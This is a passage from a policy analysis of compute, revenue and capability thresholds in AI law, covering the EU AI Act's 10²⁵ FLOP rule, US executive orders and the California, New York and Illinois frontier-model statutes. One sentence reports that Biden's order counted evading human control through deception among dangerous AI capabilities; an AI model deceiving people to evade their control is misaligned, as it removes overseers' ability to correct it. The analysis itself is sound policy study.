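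The Act is less clear about a model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Developers present their arguments against classification with the notification, and only those whose models the Commission has designated individually have the right to request a reassessment after six months. The developer of a model classified under the presumption in 2025 therefore has no explicit way to get the classification removed in 2028, even if the model no longer has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them.

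Designation is meant to cover models below 10²⁵ FLOP that are as capable or influential as those above it. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which start with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of training compute. The criteria also include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences.

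Two of the annex's criteria concern how many people use the model. Under one, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users. A mediocre model could meet both, so the EU's test does not depend only on sophistication. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, examines this approach. But reach, unlike training compute, can be measured only after a model is available.

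### What the Commission counts

The guidelines introduced a second, lower threshold. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which the Commission found too vague for companies to check their models against. The Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

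The threshold is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds it but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one narrow task. The rule thus uses compute as a proxy, and other facts about a model can exclude it above the threshold or include it below.

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that the Act's preamble associates with generality. But the relationship between parameters and computation has become loose, as the Commission's own sample shows. One model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP despite having only 600 million parameters, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

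Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

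The one-third threshold is far above the compute that fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model, usually takes. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute of the main run, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet they cited estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Someone can also remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission describes its criterion as mainly forward-looking and acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it.

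The one-third rule can also treat the same amount of compute differently depending on whether it is used to modify a model or train a new one. Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify another developer's model, which originally took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This is less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test the company has no duties for the modified model. If it had used the same amount to train a new model, it would have crossed the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still hold the company responsible by pointing to a significant change in the model, but its decision would then rest on that change rather than on the amount of compute.

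When measuring a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must generally count all computing that contributes to its capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating private artificial training data, even examples the developer later discards. They need not count computing used for failed experiments, safety tests or generating publicly accessible artificial data. Read literally, the last exception would let a developer publish its artificial data and then leave out the computing that produced it.

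Developers may use any estimating method they believe to be accurate within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore be acting properly even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵. This matters little for the largest models, which exceed the threshold many times over, but a model near the threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the estimate.

A larger difficulty is that the figures come from the developers. An open letter to EU leaders asks the EU to develop the capacity to verify those figures, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission now has legal means to press developers for answers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models,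 block market access*.

### From a handful of models to dozens

When EU negotiators settled on the threshold in 2023, it covered very few models. Kumar and Manning count four above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of that year. In its 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission still attributed models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies" and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

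The threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, but only about 2% of that of Grok-3, released two years later. Lawmakers would have had to raise it to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations by early 2025 to keep it at half of the largest training run.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the world's total computing for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a projected rate of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the projection. They assumed that 40% of total AI computing would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

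They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for roughly 90% of the compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest accounted for most of the rest. The least certain assumption was the single largest model's share, which had varied widely in the past, so they drew it at random from a broad range. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

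The table gives the median number of models above each line, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The totals include every model released up to that date, whereas the forecast of 14 to 16 models for a relative threshold counts only new releases in a single year. The differences between the rows allow a fairer comparison and imply about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The fixed threshold would therefore cover about three times as many new models in 2028 as a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run.

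A rough calculation shows why the relative count stays level. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, a typical value in the simulations. The year's total is then about 6.3 times the largest run. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of that total, or about 5.6 times the largest run. If they average 0.4 times the size of the largest, there are about 14 of them. This calculation uses only relative sizes, so the count doesn't rise when the world's total compute does.

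The forecast's medians are probably too low because it depends on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. It also leaves out modified versions, which could add to the total. But it counts models that nobody offers in the EU, and some that are too old or too specialised for the rules to matter much. Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. However, some of those ranges were very wide, and the test used the same years from which they had taken the pattern.

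Even if only 51 models exceed the threshold by the end of 2026, the low end of the range, that is too many for all of them to be "the most advanced". The presumption would therefore be wrong about many of them under the Act's own definition, and developers would have to rebut it one model at a time in a procedure meant for exceptions.

### Why the number is still 10²⁵

The Commission can correct this without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes adjusting the threshold when necessary as an obligation, but the Commission decides when an adjustment is necessary.

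Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September, but preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

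Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold and that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months. The EU then amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10²⁵ in Article 51 and marks no amendment there, and the Commission's website still showed that version in late November. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published a draft delegated act to change the number.

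The delay weakens the argument that a compute threshold is safe as long as someone has the power to update it. The Commission has had that power since the Act came into force, but it has reason to hesitate because companies plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply. France and Germany want a higher threshold partly to help their own companies, and a change made for that reason may not make the threshold track risk better.

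Raising the threshold once would reduce the number of models above it only temporarily. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 would cut the number from 77 to 24, but two years later it would be 81. To keep the number near two dozen, where it was at the end of 2024, the Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years.

The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run, which would fit a definition based on the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning sketch a version where a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model within a factor of ten of its training compute. Developers would need to know how much compute their biggest competitor had used, which companies rarely publish. The Commission receives such figures in notifications and could announce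 a new threshold each quarter without naming the model behind it. Developers would then have less warning than under a fixed rule, and one very large run could suddenly exempt many models.

### Capable models below the line

Raising the threshold, by either method, worsens the problem of capable models falling below it. Developers keep getting the same performance from less training compute through better model designs, data and training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months).

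At that rate, the compute needed halves 4.5 times in three years, which reduces it by a factor of 2⁴·⁵, or about 23. A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ in 2026. At the slow end of the range, the figure is 1.7 × 10²⁴. At the fast end, it is 6.8 × 10²², which is below the Commission's indicator for counting as a general-purpose model. These rates describe progress in predicting text, and progress on other abilities may have been faster or slower.

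Whether this counts as erosion depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to single out the most advanced models, there is no harm in a model with 2023 abilities falling below it in 2026. But if those abilities could help someone do serious damage, they remain dangerous after better models appear, and cheaper training puts them in more hands. The Act is closer to the first view, because it defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A dangerous ability can therefore leave the strict category because better models have appeared, even if nothing has been done to protect people from it. The first view is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it, which explains some of the disagreement over updating it better than neglect does.

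Even on the first view, the threshold fails if a model near the frontier is below it. The clearest example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the best available models, on mathematics and coding tests. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation puts V3's training compute at 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Turning V3 into R1 took little additional training by comparison.

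Putting V3's total of 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold, but the model activates only a small part of its parameters at a time. The Commission recommends the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a developer has to count the operations the model actually performs.

Distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers, makes training compute an even less reliable guide to capability. DeepSeek distilled smaller models using about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Under the guidelines, the developer of a distilled model need not count the compute used to train the larger one.

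This exemption can leave a strong model far below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to write a trillion tokens of private training data. If the large model has 400 billion active parameters, writing the data takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, since running a model takes roughly a third as many operations per token as training it. Training a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that trillion, takes another 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold, although some of the smaller model's ability comes from a training run that used five times the threshold. The Commission would still know about the large model if the company offered it in the EU, but the Act might not cover it if the company kept it for its own research.

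The exemption makes practical sense because a developer that distils another company's model may not know how much compute went into it, and counting the full amount each time would push even very small copies over the threshold. But the exemption weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds are hard to game. That argument holds only for a given training method, and anyone with access to a stronger model's answers can use distillation instead.

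The threshold also does not count the computing that a model like o1 does while it answers a question. A company can therefore improve its product by letting the model run for longer on each answer, without changing the number that its legal duties depend on.

Even at the largest developers, a better model does not always take more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on the training that follows the main run, where extra compute was bringing larger gains, and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary because OpenAI would eventually need larger runs to keep improving its models.

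GPT-5 was very probably above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it used much less compute than GPT-4.5. But the example undermines the use of compute to rank models near the frontier, which a relative threshold depends on. If the EU had set its threshold just below the largest training run of early 2025, the rule might have covered GPT-4.5 but not its more capable successor.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

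Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written were likely to fail. Small models already outperformed much larger ones from a year or two before, and techniques applied after the main training run were adding abilities with little extra computing.

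Heim and Koessler agreed that the paper raised relevant difficulties but thought it was wrong about what the thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. The compute threshold can be crude as long as it is cheap to apply and works early. Better proxies for risk, such as tested capabilities or the number of users, are unavailable before training, so they cannot serve as the initial filter.

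Hooker was right that a fixed number goes out of date quickly. R1 appeared less than six months after the Act came into force, and performed close to the frontier with a third of the threshold's compute. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They had also recommended counting only the main training run, because later training used so little compute. The Commission was wiser to count both, since developers have since put much more compute into the later stages.

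Heim and Koessler make the stronger case on what could replace compute, because no other measure has emerged that a developer can calculate before training and a regulator can at least partly check. The largest training runs also still produce highly capable models, so a compute filter identifies most of the companies that a regulator would want to hear from. Their advice to update thresholds and combine them with other measures is also sound, although the EU has so far changed neither its threshold nor its list of benchmarks.

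The EU's threshold is also more than a filter. A developer that crosses it must notify the Commission and, from that moment, test its model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model, even while it contests the classification. The work required depends on what the assessment finds, so a developer with a fairly harmless model should have less to do. Still, Heim and Koessler's defence fits a duty to notify better than it fits the full set of duties in the Act.

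Their reply also deals with only one of the two kinds of error. Later checks can release harmless models that the filter catches, after some paperwork and delay. But a dangerous model that the filter misses may get no later check, because nobody has been told to look. The idea of a first filter therefore addresses the worry about 165 models much better than the worry about R1.

The EU has to rely on designation to cover a model like DeepSeek's R1. The Commission can designate a model trained with a third of the threshold's compute if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but it has to find the model first, since developers below the threshold do not have to notify it. That was easy with R1, which made headlines around the world. The criterion of 10,000 registered business users would help less than it seems, because DeepSeek also published R1 for anyone to download, and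 people who run a model on their own computers do not have to register with its developer.

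## Computing and revenue thresholds in US orders and state laws

American governments set their main computing threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. It first appeared in a presidential order in October 2023. The two federal rules that used it are gone, but California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into law. The three states reserve the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

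### Two federal thresholds and a change of president

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". It contained two definitions, which Bullock and colleagues compare. One was broad, required judgement, and covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still met the definition.

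The other definition applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a fairly small model trained on the right data might help someone design a pathogen.

Bullock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the most capable models had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a model above 10²⁶ would have used more than twice as much computation as any of them. Kumar and Manning estimated that no publicly released model had exceeded 10²⁶ by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Grok-3 came out only in February, so the threshold had no time to become over-inclusive.

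In July 2024, the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order, two months before the release of OpenAI's o1-mini, which suggested that the threshold could miss capable models. That model therefore does not explain the repeal either. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, quotes the party's promise to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation". The party objected to the whole order, regardless of its trigger.

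In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the second federal rule, an export rule known as the AI diffusion framework. It required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open models, which anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones, so its coverage would have shifted as open models improved. The exemption was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Officials objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with other countries.

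Both repeals were political decisions and provide little evidence of how well compute thresholds last. A new president can cancel an executive order with any kind of trigger. However, federal rules on agencies' own "high-impact" uses of AI, a function-based category, survived the same change of president in revised form.

### A threshold that only the government knows

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities, one of the dangers named in Biden's broad definition. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order requires officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models",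 and the order sets no numerical threshold.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. They can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The administration finished the framework's details in August but did not publish them. A covered model must reportedly be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the government's briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models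 the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

This trigger has some advantages over a compute threshold. The government tests the ability it is worried about, developers cannot easily train a model to pass or fail a secret test, and the NSA can change the standard without months of public procedure. But a company cannot work out whether its model is covered, and the public cannot tell whether the standard has changed. Leaving out open models may also increase the risk, because a developer can avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

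The government can also restrict a model without a general trigger. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used a similar phrase, so the criticism does not come only from Trump's usual opponents. Case-by-case decisions do not become outdated as fixed thresholds can, but they are hard for developers to predict.

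### California's first attempt

State legislators have had to publish their definitions. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, went through two quite different versions.

The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the second test would have covered models that used less compute.

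The final version of the bill dropped the performance test and covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts.

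Bullock and colleagues point out that the May bill was written to avoid missing capable models, and the final bill to avoid covering models that were cheap to train. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing fell by 30% a year. After three years, the same run would cost about $34 million, and a model would need about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered. The cost test would have nearly tripled the effective threshold without any official action, while better methods were making smaller training runs more capable.

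Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A lower compute threshold would not have fully answered this objection. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is an argument for a function-based trigger.

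A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which again used 10²⁶ operations. It differed mainly in imposing lighter duties, mostly requiring developers to publish information, follow their own safety plans and report serious incidents. A poorly chosen threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light, but it still misses the same models.

### The definition three states now share

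SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

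The other two states use the same figures, New York in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both acts count compute from the original training run, later fine-tuning and other major modifications. They define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The acts exclude most of the biological models that Biden's order would have covered at 10²³, since these use too little compute and may not be general enough.

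All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarise their assessments. The main differences concern audits and who reviews the law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
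| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Independent audits of large developers | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Body that recommends updates | Department of Technology | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| First recommendations due | By 1 January 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

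New York adopted these definitions after first signing a law with different ones. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the December 2025 version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the computing cost over $5 million. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing in total.

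An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced these tests with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that this could make it easier for companies to comply in several states. But the amendment also removed New York's clause on distillation, which means training a new model on a larger model's answers. Distillation is one of the main ways to build a capable model with little compute, and under the current wording only the compute used to train the new model appears to count toward the threshold.

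Exceeding the 10²⁶ threshold has meanwhile become less unusual. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from 2026, puts only a handful of models above it but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This matters less than the similar growth above the EU's threshold because the states' heaviest duties apply to companies, which do not need a new safety framework for each frontier model. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

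### A small company and a large one

Two hypothetical companies show how differently these triggers work. A start-up with $20 million in revenue uses new methods to train a closed, general-purpose model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model matches the best in the world, including at breaking into computer systems. A retailer with $40 billion in revenue used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 to train a shopping assistant, a general-purpose model that was never especially good. The retailer has trained nothing since.

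| Trigger | Start-up's model | Retailer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's placeholder definition | Not covered | Covered |
| Biden's broad definition | Covered | Probably not covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Probably covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final version | Not covered | Covered if training cost more than $100 million |
| Trump's 2026 framework | Probably eligible for voluntary review | Probably not eligible |
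| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered, with the heaviest duties |

The state laws impose no duties for the more dangerous of the two models. If the start-up used 2 × 10²⁶ operations for its next model, it would become a frontier developer and would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. It would not need a framework for catastrophic risk. The EU's lower threshold would cover both companies if they offered their models there.

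The revenue test counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, so the retailer would have to maintain a framework even though almost all its revenue comes from selling other things. Its position in Illinois is less certain, because New York covers a person who "has trained" a frontier model, while Illinois covers one who "trains, or initiates the training of" one. A company that has stopped training models could argue that Illinois law no longer applies to it.

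California's legislators knew that they were leaving out companies like the start-up. In the law's findings, included in *California Senate Bill 53* (an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future. They left this gap to be dealt with later, which makes the duty to review the definitions more important.

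### The case for regulating developers

The revenue test makes these laws partly entity-based. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would go further by letting features of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing, decide whether the law applies. Many of the duties would also concern the company's activities as a whole.

They argue that the abilities of a modern AI product come from several models, the software that connects them and the computing they use as they run, so no single training figure describes the product. Some risks, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems, don't belong to a particular model. An entity-based rule also applies before the next model exists, which matters because dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

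A rule that covers the company also avoids some awkward questions about which models to count. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be covered because of where its design came from, and what should happen if human researchers did half the work.

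Ball has since linked the idea to free speech. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he considers whether regulation would become impossible if courts granted AI models constitutional protection. He thinks it would not, and says this is part of why he has always focused on the companies rather than the models.

The state laws get only some of these benefits because their revenue thresholds apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even then, the required framework covers only a company's frontier models. A small model with dangerous abilities, as o1-mini might have been, remains outside the framework even if a large developer releases it. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

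The most serious objection to entity-based regulation is that it misses small companies with capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so only large developers can build them. This is a good answer for the newest abilities but a weaker one for those a few years old, because falling training costs bring them within reach of smaller companies, as DeepSeek demonstrated. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose to rely on entity-based rules alone, and a law against a known danger could apply to companies of any size.

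A company might also split itself up to stay below the revenue threshold. New York and Illinois prevent the simplest versions of this by counting the revenue of any business that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. But a technology giant could pay for an independent laboratory's training runs without controlling the laboratory. The laws might then cover neither company, because the laboratory could have little revenue and the giant would not have trained the model.

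Revenue is also a poor sign of danger. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on computing and have no product to sell. None of the three states would treat it as large, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending test probably would, as would New York's original law. The states' revenue tests also cover fast-growing companies late, because they use the previous year's revenue.

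Revenue is easier to measure than research spending because companies already calculate it, whereas a test of research spending requires someone to decide which costs count as AI research. Revenue is also a reasonable guide to who can afford an audit. A revenue threshold should become outdated slowly. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million in ten years' time would be worth about $372 million today, a much smaller change than the tenfold growth in training runs that can occur in two or three years. However, the number of AI companies above the threshold could still rise quickly if the industry's sales do.

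### Capability tests and the burden on small companies

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a framework for frontier models, which it describes as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It calls this a moving relative benchmark. Such a definition would cover the start-up's model but not the retailer's, and legislatures would not have to keep updating a numerical threshold. But like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, it would stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appeared.

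It would also be harder on small companies. To find out whether it is covered, a developer would have to test its model against the best models available, and regulators might disagree with the result. With a compute threshold, a company that spent $2 million on training can tell from its bills that the law does not apply. At 2024 prices, that sum bought about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the states' threshold. Even if computing had since become ten times cheaper, the company would still be well below the threshold.

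LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers compute an excellent initial filter and recommends capability tests as a complement. But if only models above the compute threshold are tested, the rules would never cover a model like the start-up's, as with the EU's threshold. The May version of SB 1047 would have used performance to cover such models, but this would have created uncertainty for companies below the threshold.

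A legislature could limit that uncertainty by exempting every model below 10²⁵ operations and applying a capability test to those between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Most small companies would still need only their computing bills to show that they were exempt. The start-up would have to test its model, which seems reasonable given what the model can do. Some dangerous models would still fall below 10²⁵, particularly specialised biological ones, so biological models would need their own threshold, as in Biden's order.

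### Who may change the definition

A definition in a statute has the authority of an elected legislature and is harder to overturn in court than one written by an agency, but changing it requires another law. An agency can usually act sooner and may have more expertise, although a US federal agency normally has to publish its proposal and respond to comments. The White House also reviews the most important rules, which typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

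Recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies' definitions easier to challenge. Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the Energy Department, which had decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to its reading. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that deference, so courts now decide for themselves which reading is better. They could likewise decide what counts as a "frontier" model unless Congress had clearly told an agency to define the term.

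Under a second rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Bullock and colleagues imagine a law that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions" and update the definition. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, and the department adds a capability test. A court could rule that Congress had not clearly approved such a large expansion and reject the change.

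Agencies therefore face the least legal risk when they adjust a number, and more when they replace a measure that no longer tracks danger. Congress could explicitly authorize an agency to choose a new measure, but a very broad grant could violate the constitutional rule against Congress handing over its power to make laws. Courts have rarely enforced this rule, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect stricter enforcement.

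These doctrines concern federal agencies, while state agencies are governed by their own states' laws. The three states have avoided the question by leaving the definitions to their legislatures. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation to keep up with technology, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). Legislators removed this power to address opposition to the bill, according to a later Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

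New York's new office can write rules to implement the state's law and can consider additional reporting requirements. It probably cannot change the 10²⁶ threshold, since a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute. But it does receive incident reports, which would help it judge whether the definition still works. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Department of Technology reviews the definitions. The department must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ until the legislature passes a new law.

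## Laws and contracts that turn on intelligence

Some laws, bills and contracts depend on whether a machine is intelligent or how it compares with people, so they don't give a developer a number to check, as a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations does. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a clause in their contracts, rewrote it, and then dropped it in 2026. A US bill of September 2026 would make building "superintelligence" a crime.

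### Definitions that compare machines with people

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform "tasks that normally require human intelligence". The word "normally" makes the definition shift over time. In the 1940s, armies and companies employed people to do arithmetic all day, so a pocket calculator would have counted as AI. Today hardly anyone would still say that arithmetic or route planning normally requires a person. A system can therefore drop out of the definition without changing, because enough people have started to rely on it, and by then its mistakes also affect more people.

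Congress used a longer definition in its defence authorization act for 2019. Section 238(g) lists five kinds of AI, including systems that solve tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". Another item doesn't mention human abilities and covers any system that learns from experience and improves when given data. Few modern systems would fall outside the list, since they need to fit only one of the five items, but its lower limit is unclear. One item covers systems that work in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without much human oversight, which arguably describes a thermostat. Legislators still borrow the definition, as in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in 2026.

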